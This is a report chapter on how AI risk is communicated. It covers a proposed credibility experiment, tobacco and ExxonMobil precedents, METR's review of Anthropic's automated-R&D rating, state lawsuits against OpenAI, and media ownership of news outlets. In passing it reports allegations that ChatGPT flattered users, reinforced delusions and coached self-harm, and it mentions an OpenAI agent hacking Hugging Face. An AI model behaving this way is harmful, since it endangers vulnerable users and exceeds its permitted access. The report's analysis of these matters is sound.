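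Half of the readers in each group would also see a sentence about the speaker's finances. It would say that the chief executive owns shares in the company, that the former employee has sold all of theirs, or that the scientist has never taken money from an AI company. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports a similar disclosure by a former Anthropic researcher who warned about extinction. He told an interviewer that he no longer gained anything by raising the company's valuation. A seventh group should read about a former employee who still owns shares. Without it, the researchers could not tell whether readers were reacting to the speaker's job or to the money.

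The speaker's identity would have to be obvious, unlike in Brodeur and colleagues' texts, where only a few words distinguished scientists from the news. A photograph and a short biography would help, and the researchers should check afterwards whether readers remembered who was speaking. Invented speakers would keep opinions of Musk or Altman out of the results, though readers might respond differently to someone famous. Since political differences appeared in the dial tests, the sample should also include enough liberals and conservatives to compare them.

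The survey should ask readers how likely they think a catastrophe is and, in separate questions, whether they think the speaker is sincere and whether they think the speaker is well informed. It should also ask whether they would like to try the company's products, to test the suspicion that frightening warnings work as advertising. To test whether readers will act on their opinions, it could let them donate part of their payment to a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

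Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Testing whether disclosure changes belief in the executive more than belief in the scientist requires about twice as many people per group, because the comparison involves four groups, each with its own random error. Seven groups of 788 would make about 5,500 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

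The most informative result would be how learning about the chief executive's shares affects readers' belief in the warning. The disclosure should make the executive more believable if readers expect the warning to lower the share price, and less believable if they expect it to raise the price. The experiment would therefore show whether the public thinks a developer gains or loses by warning about AI. For comparison, the same speakers would say in a second text that AI is safe. The executive's interest in saying so is obvious, so disclosure should reduce belief. Some readers could then see both texts from the same executive, in either order, to test whether the change of message makes them doubt the warning, the reassurance or both.

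## How reassurance can hide a serious hazard

In all of these experiments, researchers give people a message about AI and record how they react, so the experiments cannot measure the effect of information that people never receive or that is presented too blandly to worry anyone. Radon gets little attention even though nobody gains much from hiding its danger. AI developers do gain from public confidence, and they hold most of the evidence about their own models. Their reassurances could therefore lower concern more than the evidence warrants, whether or not they intend this.

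### Justified and unjustified reassurance

Attenuation, a fall in concern or response, is sometimes the right outcome. If a laboratory tests a house for radon, finds almost none and tells the owner, she can rightly stop worrying. Justified reassurance differs from harmful reassurance in how well it matches the evidence the speaker has at the time. A reassurance is justified if that evidence supports it as firmly as the speaker states it, and supports everything the listener will take it to cover.

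By this test, an engineer who inspects a bridge carefully and declares it sound has given a justified reassurance, even if a crack that nobody could have found brings it down a year later. Declaring the bridge sound without inspecting it would be unjustified, however long it stood. An honest engineer can still fail the test by being more certain than the measurements allow. A speaker can also fail it using only true statements, as a house seller does by praising the new roof and not mentioning that the cellar floods.

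A developer may offer reassurance sincerely because it is unaware of a hazard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses how dangerous the company's models are, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers and retroactively revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's earlier reassurance presumably fitted what it knew at the time. But if reassurances are judged only by what the developer knew, a developer could pass every time by never checking its own safeguards, so evidence it could easily have gathered has to count too.

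### Why some hazards stay hidden

In "Hidden Hazards" (1991), Roger and Jeanne Kasperson asked why some hazards go unattended until they have done serious damage. They attributed this less to secrecy than to the kind of hazard and the society facing it. Hazards they called global elusive, such as acid rain, build up slowly, cross borders and do harm far from where they began, so no single place gets a clear signal. Ideological hazards are tied to something a society prizes, which makes the benefits look larger and the harm smaller. In a town that depends on a smelter, for example, people hear more about wages than about fumes. The Kaspersons also described hazards that fall on people at the margins of society, hazards whose indirect effects the usual assessments miss, and hazards that change ways of life faster than institutions can respond.

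Losing control of AI would be a global hazard, and for now an elusive one, because it lies in the future and nobody can count its victims. AI is also very profitable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI puts AI's share of US market value at over a third, which gives many people with savings a reason to hope the warnings are wrong.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction is well known, since film studios and chief executives have both publicised it. The facts that stay hidden are narrower and less newsworthy, such as how much a model is speeding up work on its successor, or how often a safety filter fails. People would need these facts to judge how close the extinction scenario is.

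The Kaspersons' categories explain neglect afterwards better than they predict it. Climate change is as slow and diffuse as acid rain, yet it now gets a great deal of attention. In a later article, *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, Kasperson and Kasperson (1996) emphasised how institutions process a risk, which they thought would greatly shape its effects on society. That puts more responsibility on the companies, agencies and newspapers that the information passes through.

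### Cigarettes and oil

On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, with a combined circulation of about 43 million. A few weeks earlier, scientists had reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice gave 44% of them skin cancer. The companies replied that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new committee.

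One of the companies, R. J. Reynolds, already had reason to be less confident. In February 1953 its chemist Claude Teague had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Many scientists in January 1954 would still have agreed that the link was unproved. But the claim that cigarettes were harmless had much weaker support, and that support shrank every year that the industry went on casting doubt on the danger. In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

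ExxonMobil's record is easier to quantify. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents, including research papers, internal reports and paid "advertorials" the company placed in *The New York Times*. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. They also allowed for doubts that were reasonable at the time, which matters because a company should not be faulted for not knowing in 1980 what scientists established in 2000.

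Eighty-three percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. In 24 documents, none of them an advertorial, the company's staff also discussed the danger that climate policy would leave its oil and gas reserves unsellable.

ExxonMobil attacked the study, and V. Swarup published a comment on it in the same journal. A central complaint was that the study did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Mobil had placed the early advertisements, while much of the best-known research was Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes (2020) defended their conclusion in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. The complaint has some merit for the years before the merger, but the combined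 company kept running advertisements that promoted doubt afterwards, when it had both firms' research.

Anyone with access to a good library could read much of ExxonMobil's climate research. *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), a post for a campaign group, quotes the study researchers' summary that the company "contributed quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it". A company can therefore make a risk seem smaller without concealing anything, by telling specialists one thing and newspaper readers another.

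Like tobacco and oil companies, AI developers address specialists and the public separately, the former through system cards and the latter through television commercials. The comparison is weak in other respects, mainly because AI developers publicise the worst scenarios themselves. The heads of three of them signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, whereas ExxonMobil issued no comparable warning about oil.

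Insiders' public warnings also seem to match what they know privately. In November 2026, an outside evaluator reported that research at Anthropic was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that this surprised anyone, because people with inside information had been saying so loudly for some time.

The evidence also differs, because doctors in 1954 could count lung cancer cases, while there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. The comparison with tobacco therefore works best for narrower claims, such as whether a particular model is safe for teenagers or how fast research is accelerating. Developers have data on these questions, and others can eventually check their public statements against it.

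### Commercials that make AI familiar

People tend to fear familiar hazards less, and advertising can efficiently make a hazard familiar. Serazio found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency in the AI commercials he studied, including one in which AI helps with a eulogy. He argues that because AI is artificial by definition, its makers have to persuade people that it belongs in the most personal parts of their lives. He also thinks extinction warnings help to sell AI. He earlier made a similar argument about persuasion on YouTube and Instagram, which he thinks could never have earned so much without presenting themselves as places for genuine self-expression.

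Viewers cannot easily check a commercial like this against the evidence, because it does not have to make any claim about safety. ExxonMobil's advertorials made statements about climate science that critics could check, but a commercial about a book club only associates AI with friends and novels. A person who has seen it many times may find it harder to imagine the same technology helping someone build a weapon.

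The commercials could plausibly lower concern about AI, but Serazio studied the commercials, not their viewers. He calls AI deeply unpopular, so the campaign has not won the public over, though AI might be even less popular without it. Walter and colleagues' surveys are also discouraging for advertisers, since Americans' opinion of AI scientists did not improve as more of the public used AI. To test whether the commercials lower concern, researchers would have to show them to some people and not others, then ask both groups about risk.

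### What METR found at Anthropic

Safety claims are easier to assess when an outsider has seen the evidence behind them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence on one danger, that AI could take over research and development. If AI did much of the work of building better AI, progress might become too fast for people to supervise.

In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

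METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. Anthropic had reached the right rating on too little evidence. Readers of the February report had no way to know that the rating was right, and the same rating might have been wrong for the next model.

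By August the rating depended on a numerical threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

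METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

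The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered most because the estimate was so close to the threshold of 2. If the true figure could easily be 0.3 higher or lower than 1.97, and errors in both directions are equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 2 is a little under half. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance, but not enough for a flat "not yet" to convey it well.

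Anthropic did tell the public that it was less confident than before. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported this, but also wrote that the speed-up "is not believed to be a risk". It had treated a speed-up below the threshold as no risk at all. Thresholds make this mistake easy, because a gradually growing danger looks as if it has been dealt with until it crosses the line.

AI companies set the risk thresholds and also assess how close their own models are to them. In the August report, Anthropic announced updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the weapons threshold became narrower. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but a narrower one can produce a more reassuring result without making the model any less dangerous.

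On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. So the August report probably understated the acceleration but not the immediate danger. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, went further and wrote that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Five days later, and less than three months after saying "not yet", Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Some of that change may reflect real progress during the autumn.

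### The redacted evidence

The fuller study behind this verdict is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

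Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival companies speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

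Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If faster AI research is dangerous, telling every rival how to achieve it would add to the danger. But a company that cared only about its lead would black out the same details, so readers can infer little from the redactions about which motive prevailed.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Concern about helping rivals explains this decision less well, because a single ratio would probably help them much less than a training method would. The ratio would also tell the public something about the company's priorities.

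To Anthropic's credit, it let METR publish its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction had affected them. It also let METR list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore at least know that something is missing and roughly what it is, whereas newspaper readers in 1954 did not know that Teague's review existed.

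Anthropic does not always use its power to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. The company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

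Omissions are harder to spot than redactions because nothing on the page marks them. The August report covers four main threats, two involving AI systems that act on their own or automate research and two involving chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz points out that cyberattacks are not among them, although Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release that spring because it was so good at hacking. The company had warned loudly about hacking elsewhere, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding the subject. But someone who read only the risk report would see a "low" rating for each main threat and no comparable rating for the one that had worried Anthropic most in April. Altman's written statement to the Senate in 2025 is a clearer example, since he dwelt on the danger of authoritarian AI and never mentioned loss of control.

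Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it had no obligation to disclose. His new view holds only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst facts. METR's reviews make such omissions less likely for automated research, where METR had extensive access. They offer much less assurance about subjects on which no outsider has had similar access.

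### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts can force a company to hand over documents that it would not choose to publish. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT has harmed young users and that the company misled the public about its safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states still have to prove these allegations.

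According to the complaints, OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. The states allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its errors.

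OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the rest of its statement, in which the company conceded that no system can be perfect and listed parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to a user's age. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards.

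OpenAI's reply is itself a reassurance, and it does not answer the central accusation. A product can have better protections than its competitors and still be unsafe, and the existence of parental controls does not show how many parents use them or how often they work. The reply gives no figures, but OpenAI may have them, since companies seldom argue their case in a press statement on the day they are sued.

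The accusers have interests too. Attorneys general are usually elected and benefit from being seen to protect children, and all eight except Arizona's are Republicans. Similar consumer protection claims had won $942 million from Meta. These interests are a reason to wait for the evidence instead of treating the complaints as findings, though they don't make the allegations false.

Besides harm to children, the states cited the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and Idaho wrote in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them. They are in effect using the catastrophic danger that developers themselves have publicised to strengthen a case about a product that OpenAI presents as safe.

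Much will depend on what OpenAI meant by "safe" and what parents understood by it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A company handling a billion conversations a day could truthfully say that its product was safe for almost everyone, even though the chatbot gave dangerous advice a thousand times a day. The reassurance would be justified only if the company had told parents both figures, or at least had not led them to believe that the chatbot never gave dangerous advice. If the cases reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, the states can ask how often OpenAI's own tests found such answers and who in the company knew.

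## Media ownership, commercial ties and reliance on company sources

If the states' lawsuits force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, most people will learn about the documents from journalists, who decide which ones to report and how prominently. Some of those journalists work for owners who have invested in AI. Others work for publishers that sell articles to AI developers, and nearly all of them need developers to answer their questions. Any of these ties could let a developer's interests affect the news.

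Ownership is the most obvious way commercial interests can influence coverage of AI. An owner with a stake in AI can appoint a sympathetic editor, cut a budget or stop a story. Staff may also avoid stories they think would annoy the owner, without being told to. To show that ownership affects coverage, researchers have to compare how outlets with and without such an owner cover the same events, or compare one outlet's coverage before and after a sale.

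Advertising influences news coverage through the outlet's fear of losing the advertiser. Evidence of this would be a newspaper giving less space to bad news about its regular advertisers than to similar news about other companies.

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the use of its articles. The publisher then has a large customer whose contract will need renewing. If the deal affects the publisher's reporting, its coverage of the company should soften afterward while its coverage of the company's rivals stays the same.

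Reporters depend on AI companies for information and access. A developer decides who tries a new model early and who gets an interview, and it can stop responding to reporters who criticize it. This dependence can lead reporters to repeat developers' warnings as easily as their reassurances. Researchers can count how many stories begin with a company announcement and how many of the people quoted work for companies, and they can check whether critical reporters lose access.

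### Newspapers that owned television stations

The best evidence on ownership comes from the US Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. It also gave existing broadcasters, free of charge, the extra radio spectrum they needed for digital television. The federal regulator valued this spectrum at between $11 billion and $70 billion. Researchers could compare newspapers whose owners also had television stations with newspapers whose owners did not.

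Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, tested the claim that owners' financial interests lead newsrooms to play down the growing concentration of the media. They examined news stories about the looser limits on media ownership and found "substantial differences" in reporting between newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change and those whose owners did not.

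*Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page, 1997) examined newspaper editorials on giving television broadcasters free spectrum. Its result is quoted in *Media Ownership and Democracy In The Digital Information Age*, a book that argues against media concentration. Among newspapers that took a position, every one whose owner got at least 20% of its revenue from television supported the giveaway, and every one whose owner earned little from television opposed it, which is an unusually clean split for social science.

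But an editorial page is where a newspaper openly gives its owner's opinion, so the split does not show that reporters slanted the news. The book also quotes a study of more than 60 US Senate campaigns, which found that news coverage favoured the candidates a newspaper's editorial page had endorsed. That suggests editorial opinion can influence reporting, though a newspaper might also be giving like-minded readers what they want in both its editorials and its news coverage.

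Television news is harder to judge. According to the same book, Dean Alger found that ABC, CBS and NBC together gave the act 19.5 minutes in nine months of evening news, mostly on side issues such as a chip that lets parents block programmes. All three networks stood to gain from the act, so Alger had no disinterested network to compare them with, and they may have given it little time because a telecommunications bill makes dull television.

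Owners also have good reason to influence the news in ways nobody can detect, which Snider calls the paradox of news bias, so the known cases may be the clumsy ones. In January 1996 Nick Evans, whose company owned ten television stations in five states, wrote to Senator Bob Dole, who opposed the giveaway and was running for president. Evans urged Dole to reconsider and reminded him of the stations' influence. One of Evans's managers delivered the letter just before the Iowa caucuses, an important early vote in the nomination contest. Snider and Page think Evans put this in writing only because he couldn't get a meeting with Dole.

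They warn against generalising from the case because the stakes for owners were so high. Other research supports that caution. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how closely the language of US daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Publishers respond to readers' preference for news that agrees with them, and this preference accounted for about 20% of the variation between newspapers. The owner's identity accounted for far less.

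Both findings can be right. An owner may let the market set a newspaper's politics and still take an interest in a law worth billions to his other businesses. Most AI stories have no financial consequences on that scale for a newspaper's owner, but a proposal to halt the training of large models would have them for an owner who builds data centres.

### Car makers and safety recalls

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) tested whether advertising influences news coverage, using car safety recalls in the United States between 2000 and 2014. Recalls suit this test because each has a date and a named manufacturer, and some are much more serious than others. The manufacturer also wants little coverage, while readers who drive the car want to know about the defect.

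Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to car recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls. The study also provided suggestive evidence that less coverage was associated with more fatal accidents.

Readers' tastes do not easily explain this result. A manufacturer probably advertises most where it sells the most cars, and people there should want more news about its recalls.

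The bias was weaker where newspapers competed with one another for readers, presumably because a rival could print what the first newspaper left out, but stronger where they competed with online platforms for advertising. Google and Meta, which are now AI developers, took much of the advertising that newspapers lost. This may have made newspapers more dependent on their remaining advertisers, even if neither company advertised AI in them.

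Like car recalls, AI incidents are public, dated and specific to a company, so researchers could repeat the car recall study with AI developers' advertising. Nobody has published such a study, and the car results may not apply to AI because local newspapers had relied on car advertising for decades, whereas AI companies are recent advertisers and put much of their effort into television commercials.

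### Who owns what

Several people with large interests in AI own news outlets or, in Elon Musk's case, a social network.

| Owner | Outlet | Since | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | X, formerly Twitter | 2022 | Controls xAI, which develops the Grok models |
| Jeff Bezos | *The Washington Post* | 2013 | Founded Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and resells its models |
| The Ellison family | CBS News and CNN | 2025 and 2026 | Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI |
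| Marc Benioff | *Time* | 2018 | Runs Salesforce, which sells AI agents and has invested in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | TBPN, a talk show | 2026 | Develops ChatGPT |

The Ellisons' holdings have grown fastest. Paramount, the owner of CBS, completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, on 6 October 2026. *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (Fischer, 2026) calls David Ellison, Larry's son, one of the most powerful people in culture and business. CBS News, one of the newsrooms involved, reported on the merger in *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (2026).

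The leaders of both newsrooms kept their jobs. According to *Paramount Skydance closes $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (2026), Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News, told staff that nothing would change right now. Mark Thompson, who runs CNN, wrote that he was confident the new leadership would support its tradition of independent news. Promises made on the first day are weak evidence of what will happen later. The company also has to cut $6 billion in costs over three years, probably by eliminating thousands of jobs. If the cuts reach the newsrooms, the remaining reporters will have less time to check what companies tell them, regardless of the Ellisons' views on AI.

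Musk's case is different because X employs no reporters and has no front page, but its owner can influence which posts people see. SpaceX announced in early February 2026 that it was buying xAI, as Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) notes that xAI's parent company already owned X, so one business now includes rockets, an AI developer and a social network. Neri and Cozman used posts on X to trace the first wave of worry about existential risk, to which Musk had contributed.

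### Who gains from alarm and who from calm

A media owner with a stake in AI can benefit from both reassuring and alarming coverage. Oracle earns more when developers train larger models, so the Ellisons would lose money from a pause in AI development or from rules that delayed new data centres. Calm coverage of catastrophic risk serves their interests, but so does alarming coverage of Chinese progress, which helps to justify building faster.

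Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. Alarm about OpenAI's models could help him, because a pause would give his company xAI time to catch up with stronger rivals. He could not benefit in this way from alarm about xAI's own models, and regulators have scrutinised the company since its chatbot spread sexualised images.

Bezos and Benioff both have ties to Anthropic, which warns about AI risk more loudly than most developers. But Amazon and Salesforce sell AI to other businesses, and those customers want to hear that it is reliable. Benioff, who owns *Time* and is an investor in Anthropic, interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on stage at Salesforce's annual conference in September 2026.

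Media companies also need an audience, which gives them a reason to favor alarming coverage whoever owns them. In a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, those that emphasized threats to society more tended to attract more views and comments. A channel funded by advertising could learn to emphasize such threats without any instruction from its owner.

Snider and Page distinguish company bias, which favours one firm, from industry bias, which favours a whole sector. A network shows company bias when it praises its parent company's films, and broadcasters show industry bias when they all ignore a giveaway to broadcasters. Diverse ownership is a good remedy for company bias, since an outlet tied to Anthropic has no reason to protect OpenAI, or vice versa. It does little about industry bias, because Musk, Bezos, Benioff and the Ellisons would all lose if governments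 sharply restricted AI. The public is therefore more likely to miss a story that would embarrass the entire industry than one that would embarrass a single developer.

### Publishers that license articles

Far more outlets have a licensing deal with an AI company than an owner with a stake in one. In May 2024 OpenAI announced an agreement with News Corp covering *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Sun* and other titles. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), ChatGPT can display their articles and News Corp shares "journalistic expertise". The *Guardian* made a similar deal to license its journalism in February 2025, and OpenAI (2025) said the newspaper would also introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, across the organisation.

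The number of deals has kept growing. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use News Corp's content. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Future, a publisher of specialist magazines and websites, announced in December 2026 that it had renewed its agreement with OpenAI (Future, 2026).

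Fifty million dollars is less than 1% of News Corp's annual revenue of more than $8 billion. But the articles already exist, so most of the money is profit. Publishers may also come to depend more on this money as chatbots answer questions that once sent readers to newspapers' own sites. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) argues that the buyers set the price and publishers lack the leverage to change it. A publisher in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with its buyers.

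Some news publishers are also suing AI companies. By Tobitt's count, publishers and others had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI by June 2026, led by *The New York Times*, and about six against Perplexity, an AI search company whose opponents in court included CNN. A publisher suing an AI company benefits if the public thinks that AI companies steal. That accusation is different from recklessness about human extinction, but both make the companies look untrustworthy.

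The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI, then settled the lawsuit by signing a commercial agreement with the company. Comparing *Folha*'s coverage of OpenAI before and after the settlement could be a first step in finding out whether such deals affect the news.

A single article is very weak evidence that a commercial tie has shaped coverage. Tom's Hardware, which asked whether Anthropic's warning was "more marketing hype", belongs to Future, which has a deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But many writers with no such tie have asked the same question, and the connection would be worth pursuing only if Future's sites treated OpenAI's warnings more gently. *The Wall Street Journal* has licensed its articles to OpenAI since 2024 and still reported financial details of an OpenAI purchase that the company had not disclosed.

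### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI announced its purchase of TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, on 2 April 2026. On TBPN's live programme, which runs for three hours each weekday, former entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays cover technology companies in the style of a sports broadcast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had been guests before the purchase.

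OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and called this "foundational to their credibility". Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan said on air that because the show was live, nobody needed to approve anything.

The rest of the arrangement is less reassuring. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who oversees the company's dealings with governments. In the same announcement, the executive Fidji Simo praised the hosts' "comms and marketing instincts" and looked forward to using their talent outside the show. Coogan and Hays will therefore interview people about an industry while helping one of its companies present itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman had also invested in Coogan's first company and had known him for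 about 13 years.

Fortune (2026) repeats a report that OpenAI paid in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars for TBPN. TBPN had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped for $15 million in 2026. A price of $200 million would be 40 times the expected 2025 revenue. OpenAI planned to wind down the advertising business, so it evidently did not buy TBPN for that income. It may have wanted the two hosts' skills or an audience of technology workers. Fortune also notes that OpenAI had struggled with its public image for over a year.

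Ending advertising on TBPN means sponsors can no longer pressure the show by threatening to leave, but it also makes the show dependent on its owner for money. A promise of editorial independence is most valuable when an outlet could survive a break with its owner, and TBPN probably could not without advertisers.

Axios doubted whether executives of competing companies would still appear. If they stay away, the guests will increasingly be OpenAI's partners and investors, even if nobody interferes with bookings. An easy way to measure this effect would be to compare how many guests worked for Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI in the year before the purchase and the year after.

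TBPN's viewers at least know who owns it and can be more skeptical of what they hear, but someone reading a newspaper article about OpenAI rarely knows whether the publisher has a licensing deal with the company.

### Where reporters get their information

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

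The study covers news from before ChatGPT, and it counted any company with an AI product to sell as "industry". It is still useful because it shows that reporters were already relying on companies for the subjects of stories as well as for quotations. Nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Musk, who was warning about AI at the time, so relying on industry did not mean reporting only good news.

A reporter can depend on companies for a story's subject without depending on them to judge the claims. Warnings from chief executives Amodei and Altman prompted ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), but the reporter put their claims to outside analysts, who supplied much of the judgement. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology said people were right to feel that "we're doing something dangerous". Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk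 received more media hype than its likelihood deserved.

Studies need to count both the sources that stories quote and what prompted each story, because the ABC article would look fairly independent on the first measure and led by industry on the second.

### Korean articles and the comments below them

In a much larger study, *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) applied the social amplification framework to news coverage in South Korea. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. All had appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal. The researchers also collected 68,393 comments, taking up to the top ten from each article, ranked by likes minus dislikes.

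They split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences and used a language model to group sentences with similar meanings. They grouped the comments the same way, but kept each one whole and dropped the very short ones.

The largest groups of sentences in the articles concerned business, including companies adopting AI, robots, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. Commenters also wrote about shares, but more angrily, and their largest topic was short selling (betting that a price will fall). They complained about losses on cryptocurrencies and argued about the regulation of games. None of the six largest topics in either the articles or the comments was about danger from AI as such.

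Kim and Jung then compared both collections with a list of 22 risks. They turned each risk's definition and each group of texts into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A is the vector for the risk, B is the vector for the texts, and the result is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Kim and Jung treat scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful.

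| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of information (0.482) |

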